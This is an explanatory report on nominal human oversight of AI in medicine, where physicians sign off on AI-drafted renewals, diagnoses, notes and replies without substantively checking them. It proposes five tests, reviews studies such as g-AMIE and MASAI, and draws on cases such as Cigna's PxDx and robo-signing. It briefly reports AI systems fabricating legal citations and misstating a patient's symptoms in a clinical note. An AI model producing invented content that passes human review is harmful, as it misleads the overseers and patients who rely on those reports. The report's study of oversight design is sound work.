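# Nominal Human Oversight: Professionals Who Sign for Work Done by AI

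## What it means for a professional's role to be nominal

A professional has a nominal role in a decision when they are formally responsible for it but have little or no effect on its content. In a substantive role, the professional's own judgement can change the decision and does so when the case calls for it. Nominal roles existed long before artificial intelligence (AI), but they have become a practical problem in medicine because software can now do a good part of the reasoning in a consultation, while licensing laws still require a licensed person to perform, supervise, review or approve the work. Such a rule is a presence requirement. On paper, a clinic can often meet it as well with a doctor who only presses a button as with one who thinks about every case.

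### What a licence reserves, and what software can do

New York is a typical example. The New York State Education Department's *Article 131* defines practising medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating on or prescribing for any human illness, injury or physical condition, and allows only licensed or otherwise authorised people to do it. A licence requires a medical degree, experience, an examination and good moral character. Some people may practise without one, but several of these exceptions still involve a licensee. Residents in public hospitals and hospital interns, for example, may practise only under a licensed physician's supervision. Under federal law (U.S. Code, 2015), a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on a licensed practitioner's prescription, and may refill it only with the prescriber's authorisation.

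These provisions determine who may diagnose and who may prescribe. The New York definition does not specify how much of the reasoning behind a diagnosis must be the licensee's own, and there was little need for it to do so before computers could reason about patients.

The licensee is usually tied to the act by a sign-off, a recorded approval by which a professional takes formal responsibility for an output. In an electronic record, it may be a single click that attaches a name and a time to an order. Even if nobody checked the order, the pharmacy can then fill the prescription and a court can trace the decision to a person. Anyone who reads the chart later will tend to assume that somebody did check it.

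Software can now do most parts of a medical consultation. A chat program can ask the patient about symptoms and past illnesses, and a language model can turn that history into a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Programs called ambient scribes draft the clinical note from a recording of the conversation between doctor and patient. Other tools prepare orders for tests or drugs, or write replies to the patient's follow-up messages. Much of this is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. People still do the hands-on work, such as feeling an abdomen or stitching a wound, but a large share of outpatient medicine involves no hands-on work, and prescription renewals involve almost none.

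### An invented case

Utah has begun a real pilot of renewals by AI. The clinic described here is invented, and its arrangement is plainer.

Many of the clinic's patients take the same medicines for years. When one of them asks for a renewal, an AI system reads the request and the chart, checks the dose and the latest laboratory results, writes the renewal, and adds a one-line explanation, such as "Stable, labs current, renew for 90 days." At the end of the day a physician approves or rejects each renewal, and none goes to the pharmacy without her approval. On a normal evening she has twenty minutes for 120 renewals, or ten seconds each.

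One evening the queue contains a renewal of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise blood potassium. Last week another hospital found this patient's potassium dangerously high, but the result reached the clinic as a scanned letter, which the software does not process. A physician who saw the letter would stop the drug and repeat the test. The physician reviewing the queue sees the line "Stable, labs current" and approves the renewal.

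### Five tests

Whether her role is nominal depends on five questions:

- Does the reviewer have the information that would reveal a wrong output?
- Does the reviewer have the time to use it?
- Does the reviewer have the competence to recognise the error?
- Does the reviewer have the authority, in practice as well as on paper, to decide otherwise?
- Would the review in fact change wrong outputs?

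The invented physician does badly on information, though the letter is in the chart and she could open it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer searches for cues that something is wrong and acts once the evidence is strong enough. They separate three conditions: the cues have to be available, the reviewer has to be able to notice them, and the reviewer has to interpret them correctly. A scanned letter behind three menus is barely available, and a screen that reads "labs current" gives her no reason to look for it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require only enough knowledge of the situation to achieve the purpose of the review, so she could pass without knowing everything about the patient.

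Ten seconds is not enough time to open the letter, let alone read it, but reviews this short are not unusual. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, cites an estimate from the European border agency that a guard has on average twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he described automated decisions that a person looks over for three to five seconds. Time is not the only constraint. Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as a separate condition, which includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task. Their example is a job monitoring self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing the ninetieth renewal of the evening is somewhat similar.

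A physician may not be competent to check everything in her queue. Any physician understands potassium and lisinopril, but the queue may also contain a drug that a transplant specialist started, whose dosing she has never managed. She may also lack knowledge that has nothing to do with medicine, namely how the program goes wrong. Wagner points out, about drivers of partly automated cars, that machines make different errors from people and that people find those errors hard to predict. A physician knows from experience how a tired resident goes wrong, but she may have no idea that this program skips scanned letters.

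She has a Reject button, so formally she has authority. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work or reviewer actions that the workplace ignores by default. More often the option is real but burdensome to use. Suppose each rejection requires her to fill in a form and telephone the patient, and the clinic's manager watches how fast the queue empties. Gaube and colleagues list effort and economic cost among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and here both discourage her from rejecting. Wagner describes police officers who search air passengers based on an algorithm's leads. In theory they are free to ignore a lead, but he thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system.

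The question about effect is decisive. Answering it requires comparing the renewals that reach the pharmacy after her review with those that would have reached it without one. If the wrong ones go out either way, her role is nominal, however conscientious she is. The other four questions help explain a failure, and they are practical because an outsider can investigate them by timing the review, looking at the screen and reading the clinic's rules. A reviewer who has information, time, competence and authority can still fail on effect because she doesn't care or has stopped looking. Sterz and colleagues address the first possibility with their last condition, "fitting intentions", which requires the person to want to reduce the risk.

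Their full list is causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and they argue that the first three together are enough for moral responsibility. If they are right, a clinic that gives its physician ten seconds and a misleading summary makes her formally responsible for the renewal but removes the conditions under which she would be morally responsible for it.

A professional's role can be nominal for some errors and substantive for others. The hypothetical physician would probably notice a renewal for ten times the usual dose, since the dose is on the screen. Her role is substantive for that error but nominal for anything in a scanned letter. So it makes little sense to call her role nominal or substantive without saying for which errors.

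### Why frequent agreement proves nothing by itself

The obvious way to identify a nominal reviewer is to count how often she disagrees with the machine, as Wagner proposes. He uses the term quasi-automation for systems that are automatic in all but name because the human in them only rubber-stamps, and he gives seven criteria for spotting them. Four match the questions above: time, qualification, access to information and authority. The other three are the support the worker receives, whether the worker has to adapt to the system or the reverse, and how much liability the worker bears. Under authority, he says that operators should change decisions regularly, and that one who disagrees only very rarely is highly likely to have too little agency.

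That inference depends on how often the machine is wrong, which Wagner leaves out. Suppose the clinic's software prepares 1,000 renewals and ten of them are wrong. The table compares four possible reviewers. Concordance is the share of cases in which reviewer and AI agree. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision.

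| Reviewer | Concordance | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every chart and rejects exactly the ten wrong renewals | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects five wrong renewals and five correct ones | 99% | 50% | about 0.5% |
| Rejects ten renewals at random | 99% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Three of these reviewers have the same concordance, although they range from perfect to useless. The perfect reviewer's concordance is only one percentage point away from that of the reviewer who never looks. Frequent disagreement doesn't show that a reviewer is good either, since the random reviewer disagrees exactly as often as the perfect one, and nearly all of her disagreements harm somebody. Gaube and colleagues address this in their description of the most demanding form of effective oversight, in which the person intervenes on erroneous outputs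 and leaves sound ones alone.

A high rate of agreement becomes evidence of nominal review once the machine's error rate is known to be high. If 200 of the 1,000 renewals were wrong and the reviewer agreed with 99% of them all, then she rejected ten, and at least 190 wrong renewals went to the pharmacy. Wagner's rule of thumb would be right about her, but it would be wrong about a careful physician whose software is very good.

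That physician is a hard case for any definition. Suppose she opens every chart, reads the letters, thinks about each patient, and in a whole year finds no errors because there were none. Her approvals did not change the content of any renewal. Her role was still substantive, because the question about effect concerns what she would do with wrong outputs, and she would have responded differently to a wrong renewal. One may fairly doubt whether the clinic needs her review, and so whether her year was well spent, but the review was real.

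It is hard to prove that a professional's role is nominal. The approval log of a clinician who reviews each prescription renewal looks the same as the log of a colleague who approves everything unread. To tell them apart, somebody has to check whether the clinician opened the charts, whether she can explain a given approval, or what she does when an auditor slips a deliberately wrong renewal into the queue.

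### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Policy documents usually call for a "human in the loop" in the hope of securing a real review. Under this arrangement, an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. A human "on the loop" watches a process that runs by itself and can step in. When the human is "out of the loop", outputs take effect with nobody ready to stop them.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the spatial metaphors "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure a difference in causal structure. They say a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to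 a switch.

A small software change could turn the clinic's physician from a gate into a switch. At present no renewal leaves the queue until she clicks, so she is a gate. If the system sent every renewal at six o'clock unless she had stopped it, she would be a switch. A widely used scale of automation puts approval and veto at neighbouring levels, and Baum and Laux object that this treats a change in kind as one more increment. Their corrective category is broad. It includes a physician who audits last month's renewals and adjusts the system for next month, and one who decides beforehand which drugs the system may renew, though neither can stop an individual renewal from going out tonight.

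A mandatory sign-off counts as constitutive on this account, however routine it has become, but Baum and Laux hold that the person who gives it can be providing no oversight. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the operation and to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement does not meet this definition. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month study of university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) likewise write that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

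The physician in the invented clinic is indispensable, because if she goes on holiday and nobody replaces her, no patient gets a renewal. But her click controls only whether and when prescriptions go out. It has no influence on who gets which drug or at what dose. A law that requires her click secures her power over timing, but the patient with high potassium needed her to influence the choice of drug or dose.

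Baum and Laux make a further, more debatable claim. They define oversight as a corrective role, so that nobody oversees a process merely by being a necessary part of it. The definition sounds odd on its own, because a physician who reads the charts and rejects the bad renewals is surely overseeing something. They reply that one person may hold both roles, but that someone who has to act for the process to run has an interest in keeping it running, and may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest having a second person, outside the daily work, review patterns across many decisions, or designing the software so that it makes disagreements visible. One can accept their warning without accepting the definition, since knowing a person's place in the process tells us almost nothing about whether wrong outputs get through.

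They also note that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The physician is a gate for the renewals in her queue, but not for the software's choice of which requests count as routine or for the sentence that summarizes each chart. Wagner found the same arrangement in Facebook's content moderation, where an algorithm determined which complaints a human reviewer saw.

That summary sentence also matters for another distinction in the same paper, between "complementary" and "hybrid" arrangements. In a complementary arrangement, the person forms a judgement separately from the machine, as when a radiologist looks at the mammogram as well as at the AI's marks on it. In a hybrid one, the judgement could not have the same content without the machine's representations, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay. The surgeon may operate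 better with the overlay, but checking a machine requires some independence from it. The physician with the queue is not a hybrid in the strict sense, since she could always open the chart. But on an evening when she reads only the software's sentence, her picture of the patient lacks whatever the sentence leaves out.

### Delegation, bias and full automation

Doctors have always signed for other people's work, and not all of that oversight is nominal. A senior physician who delegates to a resident has some knowledge of the resident's training and habits, and can ask why the resident chose a drug. The resident also has a conscience, and has a career at stake. The senior physician may use their judgement more in choosing, instructing and questioning the resident than in checking each note.

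Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has had to decide when delegation of this kind deserves a senior doctor's fee. The federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), set out the conditions in *Teaching Physician Services* (2011). In certain primary care centres, a teaching physician could bill for simpler visits that residents conducted alone. The physician could supervise no more than four residents at once, could have no other duties during those hours, and had to be immediately available. During or straight after each visit, the physician had to review the history, findings, diagnosis and treatment plan. The limit of four and the ban on other duties protect the supervisor's time, and reviewing the history and findings gives the supervisor information about the case. These conditions would be a reasonable starting point for rules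 against nominal supervision.

Outside that exception, the same manual does not let a senior doctor bill for merely signing a trainee's note. Its examples of inadequate entries include "Agree with above" and "Seen and agree", each followed by a signature, and a countersignature alone. CMS rejects these because they don't show whether the teaching physician was present, evaluated the patient or had any involvement in the plan. An acceptable entry can still be short. In one example, the physician agrees with the resident's note except that the heart murmur is louder, so an ultrasound of the heart is in order. A correction like that is good evidence of a substantive role, because only someone who had listened to the heart could write it.

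Hospitals have turned this into advice about wording. The University of Virginia School of Medicine's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024) requires a statement with "I", "me" or "my" in it, so "Patient seen and examined by me" passes and "Patient seen" fails. The pronoun makes some difference, because a doctor who writes "I saw the patient" without having done so has written a falsehood, whereas "Agree" commits the doctor to very little. But a template can insert "I saw the patient" into every note automatically, so a compliance guide from UBMD, a physicians' group in Buffalo, requires doctors to update the template text at each visit with something specific to that patient. It also does not accept an electronic signature as an attestation. These rules govern payment, so a note that fails them can cost the hospital its fee, but the failure does not show that the patient got poor care.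 Medicare has also relaxed the paperwork where it saw duplication. Since CMS's *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students (Manual Update)* (2018), a teaching physician may verify a student's notes instead of rewriting them.

Under the five questions, a senior doctor's role can be substantive or nominal. A senior doctor who has examined the patient and agrees with the resident has a substantive role, even if the entry is only one line long. One who countersigns twenty notes from home has a nominal role in those notes, but may still be an excellent supervisor of the resident who wrote them. Even when the countersignature is empty, the resident's note was written by a doctor, though a junior one, who met the patient, whereas an empty signature on the lisinopril renewal means that no person did the work.

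Automation bias is easier to distinguish from a nominal role, because it concerns how a person thinks rather than the person's position in a decision. It is the tendency to accept an automated output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, and psychologists have studied it in many experiments. The invented physician may have no such bias and distrust the software, yet approve the renewal because she has only ten seconds, which makes her role nominal. A colleague who has an hour and the letter at hand may still defer to the software now and then, which shows some bias in a role that is still substantive. If deference becomes so regular that the review no longer changes anything, bias has made the role nominal, and giving the reviewer more time may not fix it.

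Under full automation, the software would send the renewals itself, and no physician's name would appear. The outcome would be the same for the patient with high potassium, but the record would differ, and so would the law that applies. Wagner objects that quasi-automation lets safeguards written for purely automated decisions stop applying once a human takes part, even if that person only rubber-stamps. Legislators have tried to close that gap by defining meaningful involvement. Until they succeed, a clinic that keeps a nominal reviewer may escape the rules for automated decisions while giving its patients little of what human review is supposed to provide.

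### Empty signatures outside medicine

Around 2010, American courts received huge numbers of foreclosure cases. In many states, a lender had to prove its claim before it could take a house. It commonly did so with an affidavit, in which an employee of the company that managed the loan swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's file. Some of these employees signed affidavits all day. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage said under oath that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one a minute for a full-time worker, and that he did not check what he was swearing to. The press called this robo-signing. In 2012, five large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

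Robo-signing involved no AI, so the concept of a nominal role evidently does not depend on it. The signers lacked the necessary information and time, and the affidavits would have read the same whoever signed them. Many of the borrowers did owe the money, so the figures in many affidavits may have been correct, but the signers falsely stated that they knew this. Courts rely on that statement, so a nominal signature can do damage even when the underlying decision was right. Most software leaves it unclear whether a physician who clicks "approve" is making a comparable claim ("I have reviewed this patient's chart") or only giving permission.

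Lawyers who file briefs with AI-invented citations fail in a different way. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a federal court in New York. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, which met a presence requirement in form. LoDuca did not look up the cases, although no employer had limited his review to ten seconds. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and he had the training to do it and full authority to refuse to sign. He meets or nearly meets the criteria of information, time, competence and authority, but completely fails on effect.

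The error came out quickly because a lawyer's job includes questioning what the other side has signed, and anyone with a legal database can check a citation. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, could not find them and told the court. In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two opposing lawyers and their firm $5,000. Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to catch than invented cases, however, and some litigants have no lawyer to check either.

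The lisinopril renewal has no such reader. A pharmacist may notice a strange dose or an interaction with another drug, but usually will not have the letter about the potassium. The patient sees the same tablets as before. If the patient's heart rhythm fails two weeks later, whoever opens the chart will see that a physician approved the renewal, but not that she had ten seconds to do it.

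## Who does what in AI-assisted care: documented cases

Doctors in the United States use AI mostly for reading and writing. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) by the American Medical Association, the country's largest professional body for physicians, polled 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% reported at least one of 17 listed uses in their practice. The most common, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% used it to help with visit notes or billing codes, and 28% used it to summarise patients' charts. Physicians also used it to draft replies to patients (19%, about double the share in 2024) and to help with diagnosis (17%).

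In its press release for the survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA gives a higher figure, stating that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices". That number includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how closely doctors check the software's output.

### An AI takes the history and a physician approves the plan

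Google has run the most detailed test of AI-led consultations that a doctor approves later. Its system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), is a language model that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with guardrails, g-AMIE, which may ask questions but may not give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice. A second program screens each reply for advice before the patient sees it. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

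The physician then opens a screen with the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, but she must either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician has chosen, so she is what Baum and Laux call a gate.

Actors played the patients in 60 scripted cases, going through each case three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were barred from giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had taken the history, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. A separate panel of physicians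 then graded everything.

| | g-AMIE | Junior physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sent the drafted message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The reviewers often thought g-AMIE's drafts needed editing. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message in only 55% of cases, and they thought the plan needed significant edits in half the cases. Of g-AMIE's 60 lists of diagnoses, however, the reviewers improved four, made 13 worse and left 43 about as good as before. The panel approved of the reviewer's final decision in half the cases. In 43.3% it thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% that there was too little information to send one.

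Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons. Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean, since a list that starts out good has more room to get worse. The reviewers also had no training in the task, and many of their edits, such as adding a warning to seek urgent care or removing a false detail, were of kinds that the grading captured poorly. Their recommendations for follow-up improved, while their choices of tests generally got worse. The reviewers did change the content, but they made the diagnoses worse more often than better, so it is hard to call the review effective.

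In one case from the study, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as a reason to think an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The reasoning looks sound in the note, but a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such inventions and omissions. An unasked question is harder to notice. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, more than either human group, though good clinicians would not ask about all of them either. The transcript has no answers about the rest, and the reviewer could not write to the patient to get them.

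Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician. The comparison is rough because it relies on consultations from an earlier study, but the reviews still took far longer than ten seconds each. In interviews, the reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding and wanted more options than two buttons, such as telephoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. A clinic that bought such a system to save its doctors' time would have reason to press for shorter reviews, but nobody in the study worked under that pressure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed its authors.

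Vedadi and colleagues also describe two systems used with real patients. At K Health, an online clinic, a chatbot takes the first history, then a licensed clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient directly. The French company Alan offers a chat agent called Mo, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. The doctor can correct a reply or take over the conversation, and at the end reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. This takes a lot of the doctor's time, and Vedadi and colleagues designed their own system so that doctors review its work later, partly to avoid such a bottleneck.

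### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026), from Google and a Boston hospital, reports on 100 patients who chatted with the AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE was allowed to suggest possible diagnoses to the patient. A physician watched each conversation live over a shared screen and could stop it. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient as usual.

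The watching physicians did not stop any of the conversations. They spoke up in three: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases the researchers analysed, and its first choice matched that diagnosis in 56%. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for about half of these patients, so AMIE was partly compared with a clinician's judgement.

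The study assigned one doctor to the chat and a second clinician to the visit. This is much heavier oversight than a later sign-off, so the study does not show how well a sign-off works. In 16 of the 60 surveys that treating clinicians returned (27%), the clinician reported not having had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. These patients lost little, because the clinician was about to ask them the same questions in person. If the clinician's only task had been to approve AMIE's plan, the same lapse would have left the patient with no human judgement.

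Halfway through, the researchers also replaced the underlying model with a faster one because the chat had become slow. They expected a minimal loss of quality. But a supervisor who had learned how the first model tended to go wrong was now checking a different one. In ordinary use, a software supplier may make that kind of change without the clinic noticing.

Google Research and Included Health, a US healthcare provider, are partnering on a larger trial. Google Research announced it in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* and describes it as ongoing in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

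### ScopeAI: assistants in the room, doctors afterwards

Akido already treats patients in roughly the way that Vedadi and colleagues simulated. Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* reports that a medical assistant or community health worker meets the patient while Akido's software, ScopeAI, listens and suggests questions to ask. ScopeAI then produces a clinical report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of the reasons for its decisions. A licensed provider reviews and approves every recommendation. One provider can oversee a team of assistants, which leaves time for the more serious and complicated cases.

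In July 2026, Akido announced that it was extending ScopeAI across 100 clinics, its virtual care and its field medicine, which together serve a million patients in California, New York City and Rhode Island (Pennic, 2026, *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*). The million is the number of patients these services reach, not the number of ScopeAI visits.

One advantage of this arrangement over a text chat is that an assistant in the room can see if a patient is short of breath or confused, though the assistant lacks a doctor's training to interpret those signs. The justification log should also help the approving provider if she reads it with some suspicion, because it will probably omit any symptom that the software's questions didn't cover.

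The more assistants a provider oversees, the less time she has to review each plan. If she oversees five assistants who each see three patients an hour, she has 15 plans an hour to approve, or four minutes for each, and less if she also sees the complicated cases herself. By contrast, Medicare's exception for teaching clinics allowed a supervisor no more than four residents, who are already doctors. How long Akido's providers spend on a plan and how often they change one remain unknown, so an outsider cannot tell where ScopeAI falls between a careful second opinion and the invented renewal queue.

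### Replies and notes that doctors sign

Far more doctors encounter AI in their inboxes than in consultations. When a patient sends a message through the hospital's website, a language model drafts a reply, which the doctor sees beside the message. She can start from the draft or write her own reply from scratch.

Patricia Garcia and colleagues reported in 2024 that clinicians at Stanford used AI-drafted replies for about 20% of messages on average. A 2025 study from NYU Langone Health found about the same share in a larger set of messages. At the University of California, San Diego, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to drafts spent about a fifth more time reading and wrote longer replies, but did not answer faster.

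Doctors ignore four out of five drafts, which suggests they are not rubber-stamping them, but this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. A doctor may skip a good draft because she types quickly or dislikes its tone, and may send a bad one because it reads well. The g-AMIE reviewers also found plenty to change, but the panel still faulted much of their editing.

A doctor checking a visit note written by an ambient scribe is in a stronger position than the reviewer in the g-AMIE study, who had never met the patient, because she was present at the conversation. If the note says the pain is in the left knee but the patient pointed to the right one, she can notice the error, at least while she remembers the visit. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published by Paul Lukac and colleagues in 2025, 238 physicians used one of two scribes or neither. One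 scribe cut the time they spent on notes by about a tenth, and the other made no clear difference. Physicians reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

Doctors do find errors in these notes, but their reports can't show how many they miss, because they can't report errors they didn't see. A hospital that keeps both the software's draft and the signed version could count the changes. But a low count, like an approval log, could mean either that the drafts were accurate or that doctors didn't check them carefully.

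### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-known case of doctors signing medical decisions without reviewing them comes from insurance, and the software involved was not AI in the current sense. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in *ProPublica* that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a program called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The program listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover each test or treatment. If a claim paired a test with an unlisted diagnosis, the program flagged it and a company doctor signed the denial.

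According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them that reviewers did not open the patient's file and that submitting a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. The physician in the hypothetical clinic has roughly eight times the 1.2-second average for each renewal.

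Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that the company had introduced it to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap services. It also said that the review denied nobody care because it came after treatment. That last point is true, but a patient can still receive a bill for a test she has already had.

An average over batches is also little guide to any single claim, since a doctor may have examined a few closely and not looked at the others. But the signers had very little to add unless they opened the file, because a computer can compare two codes perfectly well alone. A doctor might know that a patient had an unusual reason for the test, but that reason would be in the records, if anywhere.

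Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, but did not decide whether what Cigna's doctors did counted as the review its insurance plans promised.

### An allegation against Kaiser

In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state and federal authorities about how Kaiser Permanente, a large California-based health system, screens people who seek mental health care. The union alleges that an algorithm assesses these patients and recommends a level of care without oversight by a licensed clinician, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the *Mercury News*.

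Kaiser's spokeswoman did not respond to questions about the complaint or the technology behind the screening tool. She said in general terms that clinicians make the care decisions at Kaiser and that AI and predictive tools are there to support their judgement.

These two accounts can both be true, because a clinician may well make the final decision about therapy or medication weeks after the screening has determined how soon the patient sees someone, and whom. World Journal does not report what questions the tool contains, how much of the answers a clinician sees or how often anyone changes the recommended level of care. If the union is right that no licensed person is involved in the screening, that step has no professional oversight, not even nominal oversight. If a clinician does confirm the recommendation, the five tests apply to her as to anyone else.

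### Mammograms, where radiologists still look

Radiologists still play a large part in AI-assisted breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues tested a different division of labour in Sweden in the MASAI trial, whose first results appeared in 2023. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images. Radiologists decided whether to call each woman back.

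Radiologists made 46,345 readings for about 40,000 women in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 made for a comparison group of the same size in which each exam had two readers. The trial did not time the readings, so Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 an hour, or a little over a minute each, to convert the reduction into working hours.

A minute is less than a fast reviewer might need for a g-AMIE case, but the radiologist has the image itself and is trained to read it. Unlike a physician who has only a summary, she can form her own view of the image, whether or not the software has marked it. The score may still sway her, because she knows that a low one means the software has estimated little risk.

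MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it could not measure what the radiologists added. They had everything they needed to play a substantive role, but it is unknown how many of the software's errors they corrected.

### The cases against the five tests

The column on effect has the fewest usable figures.

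| Case | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Effect on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE, simulated patients | Full transcript and note, no contact with the patient | About 60% of a full text consultation | Experienced physicians, untrained in the task | Can edit everything, but has only two ways to proceed | Mixed: 4 of 60 lists of diagnoses improved, 13 got worse |
| AMIE in a Boston clinic | Transcript, summary and the patient in person | A normal appointment, but 27% of surveys reported no look at the AI's output | Ordinary clinic staff | Full | Not measured |
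| ScopeAI | Report and justification log | Unknown | Licensed provider | Approves every recommendation | Unknown |
| Drafted replies to patients | Patient's message and draft | Reading time rose by about a fifth in San Diego | The clinician who answers the message | Full, including a blank page | Not measured by the share of drafts used |
| AI-written visit notes | Doctor was present at the visit | About a tenth less time on notes with one of two scribes | The treating doctor | Full | Doctors report finding errors, missed errors not measured |
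| Cigna's PxDx | Patient's file not opened, according to a former company doctor | 1.2 seconds on average | Company doctors, fit with each case not measured | Formal, use in practice not measured | Not measured |
| Kaiser's screening (allegation) | Unknown | Unknown | Union alleges no licensed oversight | Kaiser says clinicians decide | Unknown |
| Mammograms in MASAI | The full image, score and marks | Not measured, about a minute assumed | Screening radiologists | Decide on every recall | Not measured separately from the software |

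## Presence: what medical law asks of the professional

A doctor can comply with most American rules on AI in medicine without correcting any of the AI's errors. The rules require acts, such as signing an order or being available during a procedure, that a person can do without thinking about the patient. Judgement is harder to observe, so legislators who want a professional to use it have to describe either its outward signs, such as the records she must read, or the conditions that make it likely.

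A great deal depends on the verb in the rule.

| Verb | What the rule requires | What would prove a breach | What compliance leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | A licensed person does the task | Nobody with the right licence did it | How much of the reasoning came from software |
| Supervise | A licensed person directs the work or is available during it | The supervisor was out of reach | Whether she looked at the work |
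| Review | A licensed person examines the case or the output | She never opened the file, or had it open too briefly to read it | Whether she thought about what she read |
| Approve | Nothing takes effect before a licensed person's sign-off | An order went out without one | Everything that happened before the click |
| Retain the ability to decide | The professional can still decide otherwise | She had no working way to reject an output, or her employer forbade it | Whether she ever uses that ability |

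The physician who renewed the lisinopril complied with any rule that requires approval. She reviewed the renewal only if reading the software's one-line summary counts as review. She could have clicked Reject at any time, so formally she also kept her ability to decide.

Approval is the easiest of these to enforce, because an inspector can search a database for orders with no name attached. An empty review is much harder to prove. The inspector would need access logs, timings or testimony, and a file that stayed open for a minute doesn't prove that anyone read it.

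### Performing: diagnoses and mammograms

California, like New York, lets only licensed people practise medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), written about the July version of a bill on AI, adds that the licensee must be a natural person, so an AI system may not diagnose or treat a patient. A physician may use AI as a tool. She doesn't have to meet the patient in person or talk to them in real time if the remote care meets the standard of care, meaning what the law expects of a reasonably careful physician in the same situation. To prescribe a drug, she needs an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason.

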